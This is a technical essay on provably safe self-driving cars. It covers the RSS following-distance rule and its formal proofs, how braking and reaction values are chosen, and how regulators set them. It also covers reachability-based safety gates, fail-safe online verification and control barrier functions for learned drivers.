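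The error is dangerous when the builder relies on strong brakes in its own car and weak brakes in the car ahead to justify a shorter gap. If a car simply brakes harder than its assumed rate b, the error does not endanger it, because the car is always further back than the calculation assumes.

Koopman and colleagues first confirmed the original formula by rederiving it from the stopping distances. They noticed the problem only when they modelled the braking in software, which is some evidence that simulation is useful even when a proof already exists.

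### What computers have checked

Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a computer check the proof. A human reader may accept a step because it looks right, while a proof assistant accepts only steps that follow from fixed rules of logic. In 2018 RSS had no computer-checked proof. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that all the RSS proofs were done by hand and some were only sketched. Roohi and colleagues wanted software that would find the proofs automatically, but they couldn't even state their problems in any of the nine tools they went through. They did find a couple of inconsistencies in the RSS paper just by writing out the definitions precisely.

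Proof assistants have been more practical, because a person can supply the argument and the software can check it. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL with an extension for describing processes that run in parallel. They found that the RSS paper's conclusion is true but its proof does not establish it.

As Crisafulli and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument is that if both cars are braking over a short interval, and the front car is ahead at the start and end of it, they cannot have collided in between. They draw two braking curves that meet these conditions but still cross in between. The mistake is much the same as the one behind the lorry example. They also object that the paper does not properly handle the sudden change in a car's motion when it comes to rest.

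Their own proof uses a smaller distance, v²/(2b) − u²/(2B), which is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, ignoring response time. For the two cars at 30 metres per second, it is 56.25 metres. They show that if the gap exceeds this distance at one moment, it will still do so at the next, however short the time step, provided the rear car follows the rule. At a gap of 65 metres, then, the rear car must already be responding, and the gap cannot fall to 55 metres while both cars are still travelling at 30 metres per second.

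This took 700 lines of proof. Extending it from two cars to any number of cars in the lane took only about 100 more, which shows how much the pairwise structure helps. Crisafulli and colleagues complain that the RSS paper calls the extension to sideways motion straightforward without giving the details. They found it far harder, because a car can drift to either side, whereas in the lengthwise rule it only moves forward or stops. Their proof needs 64 separate cases.

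The formal work also made the rule slightly less restrictive. The original rule assumes that the car might accelerate at *a* throughout the response time, even though a car can measure its own acceleration. Crisafulli and colleagues put the actual acceleration into the formula and proved that the shorter distance is also safe, which added about 200 lines to the proof. For a car holding a steady 30 metres per second, the distance drops from 69.9 to about 65.3 metres. The car can also ease off gradually as the gap closes, whereas the original rule switches abruptly between free driving and braking.

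Another machine-checked proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about programs that make decisions at intervals while a machine keeps moving. The proof covers cars that approach each other in one lane as well as cars that follow each other. It holds for every controller that stays within the rule, so a builder can replace the learned driver without proving the rule again.

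The same work proves that the safe distance is as short as it can be. If the rear car starts even slightly closer, the worst case ends in a collision. This matters to the dilemma because a better proof cannot shorten the gap once a, b, B and ρ are fixed. Crisafulli and colleagues got a shorter gap only by replacing the assumed worst-case acceleration with information the car has.

The two proofs still leave out a lot. Crisafulli and colleagues list their assumptions openly:

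- The sensors are perfect.
- Nothing except the chosen acceleration affects how a car moves.
- No car mistakes a pedestrian for another car.
- All the cars follow the same rule.
- They all stay on their lanes.

The proof in differential dynamic logic leaves out sideways motion and tyre friction. Neither proof covers junctions or blind corners, where a gate would often be needed in a city. Hasuo expects a comprehensive set of rules to take enormous effort, because even this simple scenario needs a nontrivial proof and there are a huge number of others. But finished proofs don't have to be redone, so the set can only grow.

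### How much cheaper AI has made proofs

In September 2024, Omohundro wrote under Manheim's post that he had been waiting for language models to become good at proving theorems and at turning informal arguments into formal ones. Elsewhere he argued that a programmer who has a correct argument in mind should not find it hard to formalise, because formal proofs tend to be only four to ten times as long as informal ones. The RSS paper argues for the following-distance rule in about a page, so the 700-line formal proof is rather longer than we would expect from this ratio, probably because the paper's argument had gaps.

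Two years later, AI systems could write much longer formal proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines, more than 18,000 times as many as the proof of the following-distance rule, and the agents produced about six billion tokens (fragments of words) in the process. Smaller proofs need far fewer resources. Anthropic's researchers formalised another well-known result in number theory in three days, using three personal subscriptions.

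Proving 64 cases about cars drifting sideways is a small job compared with Fermat's Last Theorem, and even Hasuo's long list of scenarios looks feasible. Anthropic's agents had a finished human proof to follow, whereas nobody has yet written down a rule for many driving scenarios. But AI systems can also find new proofs, as Anthropic notes of recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the harder part is probably deciding what the rule should be. The work of proving rules is largely no longer a reason to keep gates crude.

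Making proofs easier to produce does not make their assumptions true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who reviewed Anthropic's proof, noted that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The proof of the following-distance rule also assumes, in the motorway example, that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Omohundro himself pointed out that anyone can add a belief to their axioms and prove things from it, but if the belief is false, the guarantees that depend on it can fail.

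Someone also has to check that the theorem states what it was meant to state. Anthropic ran a program to confirm that the statement it had proved matched Fermat's theorem as written in the standard library of formal mathematics. Engineers have no agreed formal statement of what happens on a motorway to compare theirs with, and a flawless proof about a badly chosen model could give them unwarranted confidence.

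Omohundro advises making as few unproved assumptions as possible and preferring standard ones that people can test in many settings. Besides accurate measurements of the gap and the speeds, the following-distance rule depends mainly on a, b, B and ρ. The carmaker can test a, b and ρ on its own car, at least for the roads and weather it expects, but B has to hold for every vehicle the car might follow.

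## Setting the assumed braking and reaction values

The proof holds for almost any braking and reaction values a builder puts into the following-distance rule. But the choice of values affects whether the car can keep up with motorway traffic and whether many people would want to ride in it.

### The same formula with different numbers

In the motorway example, two cars travelling at 30 metres per second needed a gap of 69.9 metres. A cautious builder might assume that the front car can stop instantly, which removes its stopping distance from the formula and increases the required gap to 126 metres. A bolder builder might assume that both cars brake at 8 m/s², which reduces it to 11 metres.

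The example's braking values, 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, also appear in *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies Intel's RSS software. Intel describes them as a rule of thumb from German driving schools, but adds that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². It would like to set the limits close to what is physically possible, but finds that a wide gap between the weakest and hardest braking makes it impossible to drive in dense traffic. Its default settings, which it calls a conservative starting point, keep 4 and 8 m/s² but allow the car one second to respond and up to 3.5 m/s² of acceleration in that time.

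The gap determines how many cars a lane can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required gap at 30 metres per second, the results are:

| Assumptions | Gap (m) | Gap (s) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front car stops dead | 126 | 4.2 | 820 |
| Intel's default settings | 116 | 3.9 | 890 |
| Front car brakes at up to 12 m/s² | 89 | 3.0 | 1,150 |
| Original example | 70 | 2.3 | 1,440 |
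| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 11 | 0.4 | 6,600 |

For comparison, *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how drivers follow the car ahead, produces a motorway lane capacity of just under 1,900 vehicles per hour with reasonable settings. Other researchers thought this was too low and modified the model to produce 2,200.

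If every car had a gate with the original example's values, a lane's capacity would be about a third below the higher figure. Slowing down would increase capacity, since stopping distances grow with the square of the speed. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the lane could carry about 1,840 cars an hour, and it would reach its maximum of about 2,270 at 33 km/h. A few gated cars among many human drivers would have little effect on the total.

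The assumed acceleration also matters more when the response time is long. Intel calculates that in a city at 50 km/h, with a two-second response time, allowing for 4 m/s² of acceleration doubles the gap from 40 to about 80 metres. German drivers are supposed to keep about 25 metres. Intel therefore suggests assuming that a car never accelerates past the speed limit. Crisafulli and colleagues use the car's actual acceleration in their proof, but Intel decided against this, partly because regulators might require the full distance regardless of the car's planned acceleration.

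Intel derived its values for sideways motion from the lane width. A two-metre car in the middle of a three-metre lane has half a metre on either side, so cars in neighbouring lanes can pass each other only if neither needs more than that. With a two-second response time and equal sideways acceleration and braking, both rates would have to stay below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost eight seconds. Intel instead chose 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, which just fit within the half metre. Because these values were chosen to fit the lane, they are not evidence that a distracted driver drifts no faster than they allow.

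### A separate proof for each kind of road

The carmaker can test its own brakes, but Koopman and colleagues explain why even b, the least braking the car can count on, is hard to set. Brakes weaken when they overheat or get wet, tyres wear down, and gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope. In a tight bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, leaving less for braking. The front car may also have better grip than the follower on the same stretch of road, for example if it brakes where earlier traffic has cleared the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

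To show how much this matters, Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond and may accelerate at 0.3 g in that time, where g is 9.8 m/s². Only the braking varies. These are some of their results, in metres:

| Hardest braking by the front car | Own car: 0.05–0.1 g | Own car: 0.3–0.4 g | Own car: 0.6–1.0 g | Own car: over 1 g |
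|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674.1 | 78.8 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Each cell uses the worst values in its two ranges. The bottom row sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, so its figures assume that car stops instantly. The required gap runs from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with hardly any, to 727.2 metres, for a car on ice behind one with unlimited braking. A gate with a single proof for all these conditions would have to keep the longest gap everywhere. Koopman and colleagues write that other road users are unlikely to tolerate cars leaving a kilometre gap on a warm summer day to allow for an icy hill.

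They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. Each is a set of conditions, such as 54 to 56 miles per hour on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway. The builder proves the rule for the worst case within each region and can also test it on a track. Engineers can define the common regions narrowly to get short gaps, and cover rare conditions like icy hills with a few broad, very cautious ones. Outside all the regions, the car would usually stop.

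Onboard software has to decide which region applies. It can use weather reports, maps, messages from other cars and occasional brake tests, and can switch regions early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. It would also use prior probabilities. Traffic would never move if the gate assumed that every parked car hid a child about to run out, so Koopman and colleagues would have the car drive normally past parked cars late at night, more slowly if children are nearby, and very slowly if a ball rolls into the street. A company could begin with a limit of 20 km/h in most conditions and add faster regions as it validates them.

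Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is "just shuffling uncertainty around". They reply that the approach separates what one can prove, safety within a region, from what remains uncertain, whether the car has picked the right region. This separation is useful because engineers can measure whether a road gives the tyres at least 0.6 g of grip, and can count how often the software gets the answer wrong.

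But the mistakes can be severe. Suppose the software is set for good grip on both cars and keeps the 40.5 metres from the table, but its own car is on a slippery patch and can brake at only 0.3 g. If the front car makes an emergency stop at 1 g, the follower hits it at about 67 km/h. Conditions can also change halfway through braking, which Koopman and colleagues call especially challenging. And the choice between the rows of the table depends on the front car's tyres, which the follower can hardly observe and which maps and weather reports don't cover.

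Small regions therefore make the gate permissive enough to be useful, at least in ordinary weather, but they also make the proof of safety depend on a separate program. The gate can allow short gaps on a dry road because that program has classified the road as dry. The classification is probabilistic, so the car's overall safety is only as certain as the classification.

### How closely people follow each other

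A gate that requires no more distance than people already keep would barely reduce the car's usefulness. Several research groups have compared distance rules with recorded traffic, and their results vary widely, largely because they tested different rules.

Althoff and Lösch report the most encouraging result for the defenders in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*. They used recordings of more than 8,000 vehicles on a US highway and a boulevard. Under their rule, which is simpler than RSS, both cars brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car holds its speed until it reacts. With a two-second reaction time, their value for human drivers, the recorded gaps were too short 61% of the time on the highway and 52% on the boulevard. If the cars had driven exactly the same way but reacted in 0.3 seconds, the gaps would have been too short only 1% and 3% of the time. Althoff and Lösch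 concluded that automated cars can keep a safe distance and still fit in with the traffic.

The short following distance under this rule depends almost entirely on the assumption that both cars can brake equally hard. When both cars travel at the same speed, the rule requires only the distance covered during the reaction time, which is 9 metres at 30 metres per second. The RSS example requires almost eight times as much. Althoff and Lösch argue that tyres from different makers have much the same grip on the same dry road. That may be true of new tyres, but it doesn't cover worn tyres, weak brakes or the uneven surfaces that Koopman and colleagues describe.

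Althoff and Lösch also examined whether long gaps encourage other drivers to cut in, forcing the automated car to brake repeatedly to reopen the gap. In about a quarter of the recorded merges, the gap was already too short to be safe for a human driver before the other car merged, so following closely does not reliably prevent cut-ins. After 11% of the merges on the boulevard and 14% on the highway, the new gap was too short even for a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds. A gate would have to brake after those merges no matter how courteously the learned driver drove.

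*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) tested a safe-distance rule with a one-second reaction time and found that German drivers were too close only about 8% of the time. That was still many more violations than an earlier study had found, probably because the earlier study left out reaction time. In both German and Chinese data, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

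Measuring drivers against a fixed time gap gives yet another result. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) applied the American three-second rule to recordings that the self-driving company Waymo had made in six US cities. Just over half of the drivers kept to it strictly. The share must be lower among drivers who were following someone, because a driver with nobody ahead counts as obeying the rule.

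Adjenughwure and colleagues used a driving simulator and drone recordings of a Dutch motorway to test the gap that drivers are assumed to want in the Intelligent Driver Model. The median driver kept at least this gap for 38% to 90% of the driving time, and the share depended greatly on the driver's assumed braking ability.

None of these figures is the share of drivers who comply with RSS. Other researchers fit RSS values to observed traffic. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) does this with driving in Los Angeles, including both ordinary traffic and some dangerous moments. *SafeCast* (2025), which uses RSS to improve forecasts of other vehicles' movements, estimates the acceleration and braking limits from data for each kind of scene, partly to make the rules less conservative.

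Fitting the values this way makes it likely that the rule permits roughly what people do, but it is a poor way to find B, the hardest braking the rule assumes the front car might do. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so a recording of ordinary traffic may contain no full emergency stops, and a value of B fitted to it is probably too low.

### Who sets the values

Mobileye always meant for others to help choose the braking and reaction values. The original RSS paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called for standard minimum requirements that every self-driving car would have to meet. *Vision Zero* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, says that a good driver prepares for unexpected but reasonable events and completely ignores unreasonable ones. It suggests that driving data collected from cars could help regulators set suitable rules for each road.

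In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), Jack Weast of Intel argued that if a car had to guarantee it would never hit the one in front, whatever happened, it would always have to follow as if that vehicle had the best brakes in the world. The car would be safe but not very useful. He would tune the assumed values to local expectations, since people in Germany and Italy may have different ideas of a safe distance. Mobileye similarly compares the values to speed limits. One country might require longer gaps, while another might prefer cars that blend in with the traffic.

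Regulators have set only a few of these values. In a January presentation, IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes technical standards, listed the two it knew of. German rules let a self-driving car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking by the car itself at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

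The UN regulation, as Lexploria reproduces it, also prescribes minimum distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h the minimum is 26.7 metres, a time gap of 1.6 seconds. At that speed, the RSS formula gives 25 metres with the example's values and 52 metres with Intel's default settings. The regulator's numbers also come from convention. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, South Korea's expert told a UN working party in 2021 that the time gaps came from traffic rules and the braking values from an existing regulation on brakes.

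The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include in a set of common situations. For example, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front when following it, and a maximum speed for a pedestrian when approaching a crossing. The presentation gives these limits as symbols, without numbers. They are meant to cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

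This definition could require much longer gaps than anyone in the industry seems to want. Modern cars can brake at 12 m/s², and presumably some drivers brake that hard at a measurable rate, so a strict reader would have to raise B from 8 to 12 and lengthen the example's gap to 89 metres. Pedestrians are an even harder case, because their speeds vary so much. A review of 30 documents that accompanies the standard found average walking speeds of about 1.5 metres per second and a maximum running speed of 12.4, which is about as fast as the best sprinters in the world. In two seconds, a pedestrian would cover 3 metres at the walking speed and 25 at the maximum. Somebody has to decide the highest speed in that range that counts as reasonably foreseeable.

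According to an IEEE status report (2026), the working group has since published a guide to applying the assumptions, in April 2025, and an amendment to the standard, in May 2026. The guide includes methods for finding and validating values, and the amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user. Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, have a vote in the group, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. The companies writing the guidance are therefore largely those whose cars would have to follow it. IEEE also says that the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

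### Ordinary engineering or a matter of convention

Weast would say that choosing values this way is normal, because every driver assumes that the car ahead won't brake as hard as a racing car. Engineers do the same when they design a bridge for a maximum load. The proof remains valid, and a regulator can see and change the numbers, which nobody can do with what a neural network has learned about following distances.

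The critics argue that the builder has replaced proof with convention. If a company picks 8 m/s² because a higher number would block traffic, its choice is not evidence of how hard cars brake. The guarantee of never hitting the car in front then holds only if that car brakes no harder than the company assumed. Koopman, Osyk and Weast himself wrote in 2019 that setting limits at worst cases that are only probably true "simply buries the problem".

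This objection is weak for b, which the carmaker can test on its own car, but strong for B. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets b at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches "halber Tacho", the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. This shortens the gap at 30 metres per second to 53 metres. The study uses the formula to pick out dangerous moments in recorded traffic, so the choice is harmless there. In a gate, it would require the car to brake at 6 m/s², which the UN regulation counts as an emergency manoeuvre, whenever the gap became too short. Passengers would feel the hard braking, but it would not weaken the guarantee.

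The damage from a wrong B depends on how the builder arrived at the gap. The theorem covers both the example's 69.9-metre gap and the 11-metre gap, but only the larger one is sensible. At 69.9 metres, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the required 4 can stop in 67.6 metres, so it avoids the front car even if that car stops dead. Assuming only 4 m/s² therefore leaves a reserve that covers any error in B, provided that the road is dry and the car really does brake at 8. The 11-metre gap has no such reserve. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the follower hits it about 2.7 seconds later, closing at roughly 20 km/h.

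For following on a dry motorway, a builder can do fairly well with values from existing regulations. German rules allow the builder to assume that the front car brakes at up to 10 m/s², and UN rules let the gated car brake at up to 5 m/s² without an emergency manoeuvre. With these values, the gap in the example becomes 58 metres, or 1.9 seconds, which is about what driving instructors recommend. The loss of road capacity is noticeable but tolerable, since a lane full of such cars would carry about 1,720 an hour, roughly a fifth below the higher capacity figure for human drivers.

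## Allowing more manoeuvres and computing the proof in time

The following-distance rule covers a car that stays in its lane behind another. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, Manheim suggests that a speed limit is nearly enough, lane changes aside. This works when every danger lies ahead and the car can always stop, but it works less well where driving is hard.

### Merges, turns and crowded pavements

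Suppose the car joins a motorway where traffic moves at 30 metres per second. With the values from the earlier example, it needs 69.9 metres to the car ahead. If the driver behind takes a second to respond, the same formula requires about 103 metres behind the car. Including the car itself, the gap has to be about 178 metres long. If 1,440 cars an hour pass at random intervals, such a gap comes along about every 27 seconds, but the car has perhaps ten seconds on the slip road to find one.

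Slowing down doesn't solve this, because at 20 metres per second the car needs only 3 metres in front, but the driver behind now needs 134. The gate therefore has to check where and when the car moves over, as well as its speed.

In a turn across oncoming traffic, the car can brake safely until it crosses the centre line. After that, braking leaves it standing in the path of the oncoming cars, so the gate has to check the whole crossing before the car begins. If the car must travel 12 metres to clear the lane and accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², the crossing takes 3.5 seconds, in which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 48 metres. If the oncoming driver might accelerate at 3.5 m/s² the whole time, the distance grows to 69 metres, although that driver would reach 94 km/h on a city street.

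Beside a crowded pavement, a speed limit is enough, but it may have to be very low. Suppose people stand one metre from the car's path and any of them might step out at 1.5 m/s. A car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can drive no faster than about 5 km/h if it is to stop by the time someone reaches its path. If people are instead assumed to start from rest and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², the car can drive at up to 22 km/h.

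Manheim was right that such limits are easy to check. But whether an action is safe depends on several positions and speeds at once, and a separate hand-made rule for each manoeuvre will usually forbid more than it has to. It helps to know the most that a sound gate could allow.

### The most permissive gate possible

Engineers describe a situation by its state, a list of numbers such as the position and speed of each road user. The largest safe set contains every state from which the car can keep the guarantee for ever, whatever other road users do within the assumptions.

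For a car approaching a parked lorry, the state consists of two numbers, the gap x and the speed v. If the car can decelerate at b, it can avoid the lorry exactly when x is at least v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 25 metres. The largest safe set contains every pair of gap and speed that meets this condition.

A gate can leave the learned driver alone anywhere inside this set and step in only at its edge. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) writes the rule with a function V, which is positive inside the set and zero at the edge:

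- If V > 0, the car carries out the learned driver's command.
- If V = 0, the car carries out the command that does most to keep V from falling.

No sound gate can allow more than this. A gate that allows an action that might take the car out of the set is not sound, because outside the set, by definition, the others can do something within the assumptions that breaks the guarantee however the car responds. Any action that keeps the car inside the set is safe, because the car still has a way to continue from there. In the earlier notation, G equals S. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) similarly proves that, for robots that follow a fixed motion policy, the safe set of any correct certificate lies inside the largest safe set.

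Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study how much such a gate reduces performance. They consider a driver that learns by trial and error from a reward, with the gate on both during and after training. They prove that this driver can do as well in the long run as the best driver that never leaves the largest safe set. The gate leaves every safe way of driving unchanged and turns every unsafe one into a safe one, so the best result behind the gate is the best safe result. In simulated robot tasks, they saw no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without a gate.

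This answers the objection that a gate must damage learning. It does much less to resolve the dilemma between safety and usefulness, because the theorem compares the gated driver with the best *safe* driver. If the assumptions make waiting the only safe action at a junction, the best safe driver waits there too, so the gate does not reduce performance by that measure. The theorem also assumes a perfect gate, which is hard to compute.

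### Computing the largest safe set on a grid

The standard method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial on it. The method treats driving as a game between two players. Player 1 controls the car and tries to avoid a collision, while Player 2 controls everything else and tries to cause one. Player 2 can respond instantly to whatever Player 1 does. Real drivers don't do this, but a car that wins against such an opponent is safe against anyone who stays within Player 2's limits.

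The computer works backwards from the collisions:

1. It divides the range of each state variable into steps, which gives a grid of cells. Each cell starts with a number for how far that state is from a collision, with negative numbers for collisions.
2. It goes back one short time step. For each cell, it finds the car's best action against the others' worst response and looks up the number at the state they lead to. If that number is lower than the cell's own, it replaces it.
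3. It repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The cells that are still not negative form the largest safe set.

The final numbers are the function V. They also give the command for the edge of the set, which is the action a that achieves

max over a, min over b, of ∇V · f(x, a, b)

b is the others' action, f is the rate at which each state variable changes, and ∇V is how fast V changes with each variable. The car picks the action that makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, if the others respond in the worst way for the car.

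The method handles almost any kind of motion and finds sets of any shape. The trouble is the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per cell, it grows like this:

| Situation | Variables | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and parked lorry in one lane | 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| Car following another in one lane | 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
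| Car steering among fixed obstacles | 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| Two cars, both steering | 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 gigabytes |
| The same, with one car's steering angle | 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | 9 | 10¹⁸ | 4 million terabytes |

A computer with a hundred times the memory can handle only one more variable. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at around five. It also shows how to split a large problem into small ones and still get an exact answer, provided the parts move independently. Traffic rarely meets that condition, since braking changes the car's distance to everybody around it. Computing the set for each neighbour separately isn't enough either, because the manoeuvre that avoids one neighbour may conflict with the one that avoids another.

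Another way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate V. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes one such tool, DeepReach. Oh and colleagues report that neural approximations have extended these gates to walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed car racing, and *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies a reachability-based gate to AI-assisted motorsport. But if the network puts the edge of the safe set a few metres too far out, the gate steps in too late. The builder therefore has to prove that this second network is accurate enough to gate the learned driver.

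The most permissive gate exists in principle and is easy to compute for one lane. For a busy junction, a builder who wants a proof has to use a gate that covers only part of the largest safe set.

### Checking each plan and storing an escape

A gate only has to check whether the car's next move stays inside the set, without computing the whole set. According to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019), this check must finish before the next control decision, typically within 10 to 100 milliseconds. General-purpose verification can be far slower. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) reports a time of 64 seconds to prove one trajectory safe among six other vehicles.

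*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which introduced legal safety, makes the check fast enough to run on board. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, give a detailed design. The software repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The planner, which can be a learned driver, proposes an intended trajectory.
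2. The software computes the reachable set of every other road user, counting only motions that traffic rules allow. As the Munich researchers told Tech Briefs, they use simplified models of motion that cover everything a real road user could do and some things that none could.
3. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car can still escape.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves clear of all the reachable sets and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.
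5. If this succeeds, the car may start on the intended trajectory. If it fails, the car keeps to the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In each cycle, it either gets a new verified plan or keeps the old one, so it always has an escape.

Storing an escape also makes the gate much more permissive. Suppose an oncoming car could turn across the road in three seconds and block the intended trajectory. A gate that required a clear path for the next five seconds would reject that trajectory. But if the self-driving car can still brake safely a second and a half from now, Pek and Althoff's software lets it continue until then. By that time, the other driver has probably gone straight on.

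They tested this on a BMW 7 Series and report that the car remained safe in all 127 experiments. In one, they put a foam car in its lane and gave it a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved. In two others, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian with simulated movements. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds. The legal safety paper reports a similar result for critical situations recorded in real traffic, where the car executed only safe trajectories even with a planner that did not account for other road users.

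A gate could pass all these tests by being timid, so Pek and Althoff's other study matters more for the dilemma. They recorded a person driving a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic, four times, and checked afterwards whether the software would have accepted what the driver did. On the drive with the most rejections, it accepted 6,056 of 6,157 checks and rejected 101, or 1.64%. They went through the rejections by hand:

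| Reason for the rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an escape that existed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

The 54 unjustified rejections amount to roughly 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Most came from missing traffic rules, which engineers can add.

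This is the best evidence so far that proving each move safe needn't ruin ordinary driving. It is weaker evidence about the hard cases, because the driver had right of way on most of the route and so seldom had to find a gap in traffic. The study also couldn't show how traffic would have reacted to the gate's braking, because the gate never controlled the car. The figures also depend on the assumptions about other road users. Pek and Althoff allowed pedestrians a top speed of 2 metres per second and an acceleration of 0.6 m/s², which a jogger exceeds. If the gate had allowed for joggers, it would presumably have rejected more moves.

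The method covers only part of the largest safe set, for several reasons. The simplified models include impossible motions, and the software recognises only some safe end states, such as those where the car keeps its following distance or could still swerve into a free lane. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that braking gently for comfort also makes the car more likely to drive too cautiously, because the braking takes longer and the software has to predict further ahead. It uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

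How much the gate allows can also depend on computing time. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse, conservative check and refine it if time remains. On a crowded street, the car may only have time for the coarse check, which rules out more manoeuvres but is still sound.

Recent work keeps the stored escape and changes how the software finds it. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tries random sequences of commands and stores one that ends in a known safe state, for example at a standstill. Random search can miss a safe sequence, and the gate then rejects a harmless action. The paper gives a probabilistic bound on this loss of permissiveness. The car remains safe because it still has the sequence it stored before. *SanDRA* (2025) combines reachable sets with fail-safe plans to check driving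 decisions that a language model proposes.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search for an escape with a single inequality. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or more only in safe states, and the gate allows a command u if

ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command and α is a positive number. The inequality limits how fast the car may use up its margin. When h is large, it may fall quickly, and when h reaches zero, it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

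For the parked lorry, a natural choice is h = x − v²/(2b), the distance left over after full braking. The gap shrinks at v, and the stopping distance changes at vu/b when the car accelerates at u. The inequality then becomes

u ≤ −b + αbh/v

Full braking, u = −b, always satisfies this condition as long as h isn't negative, so the gate always has a command it can allow, which is an essential part of any such proof. At 20 metres per second with b = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the gate forbids accelerating from 45 metres away, requires braking at 4 m/s² at 35 metres and requires full braking at 25 metres. The most permissive gate would do nothing until 25 metres. With α = 5, the gate comes close to this, forbidding acceleration only from 29 metres. But a real gate checks at intervals and real brakes take time to act, so some margin is necessary, and passengers will prefer the smaller α.

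In this example, h describes the largest safe set exactly, so only α makes the gate more restrictive than it needs to be. For a car that steers, finding a good h takes most of the effort. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) build a gate that corrects a car's steering near one stationary obstacle. The settings they could prove safe by hand were "impractically conservative", so they wrote an algorithm to prove that less conservative settings are safe.

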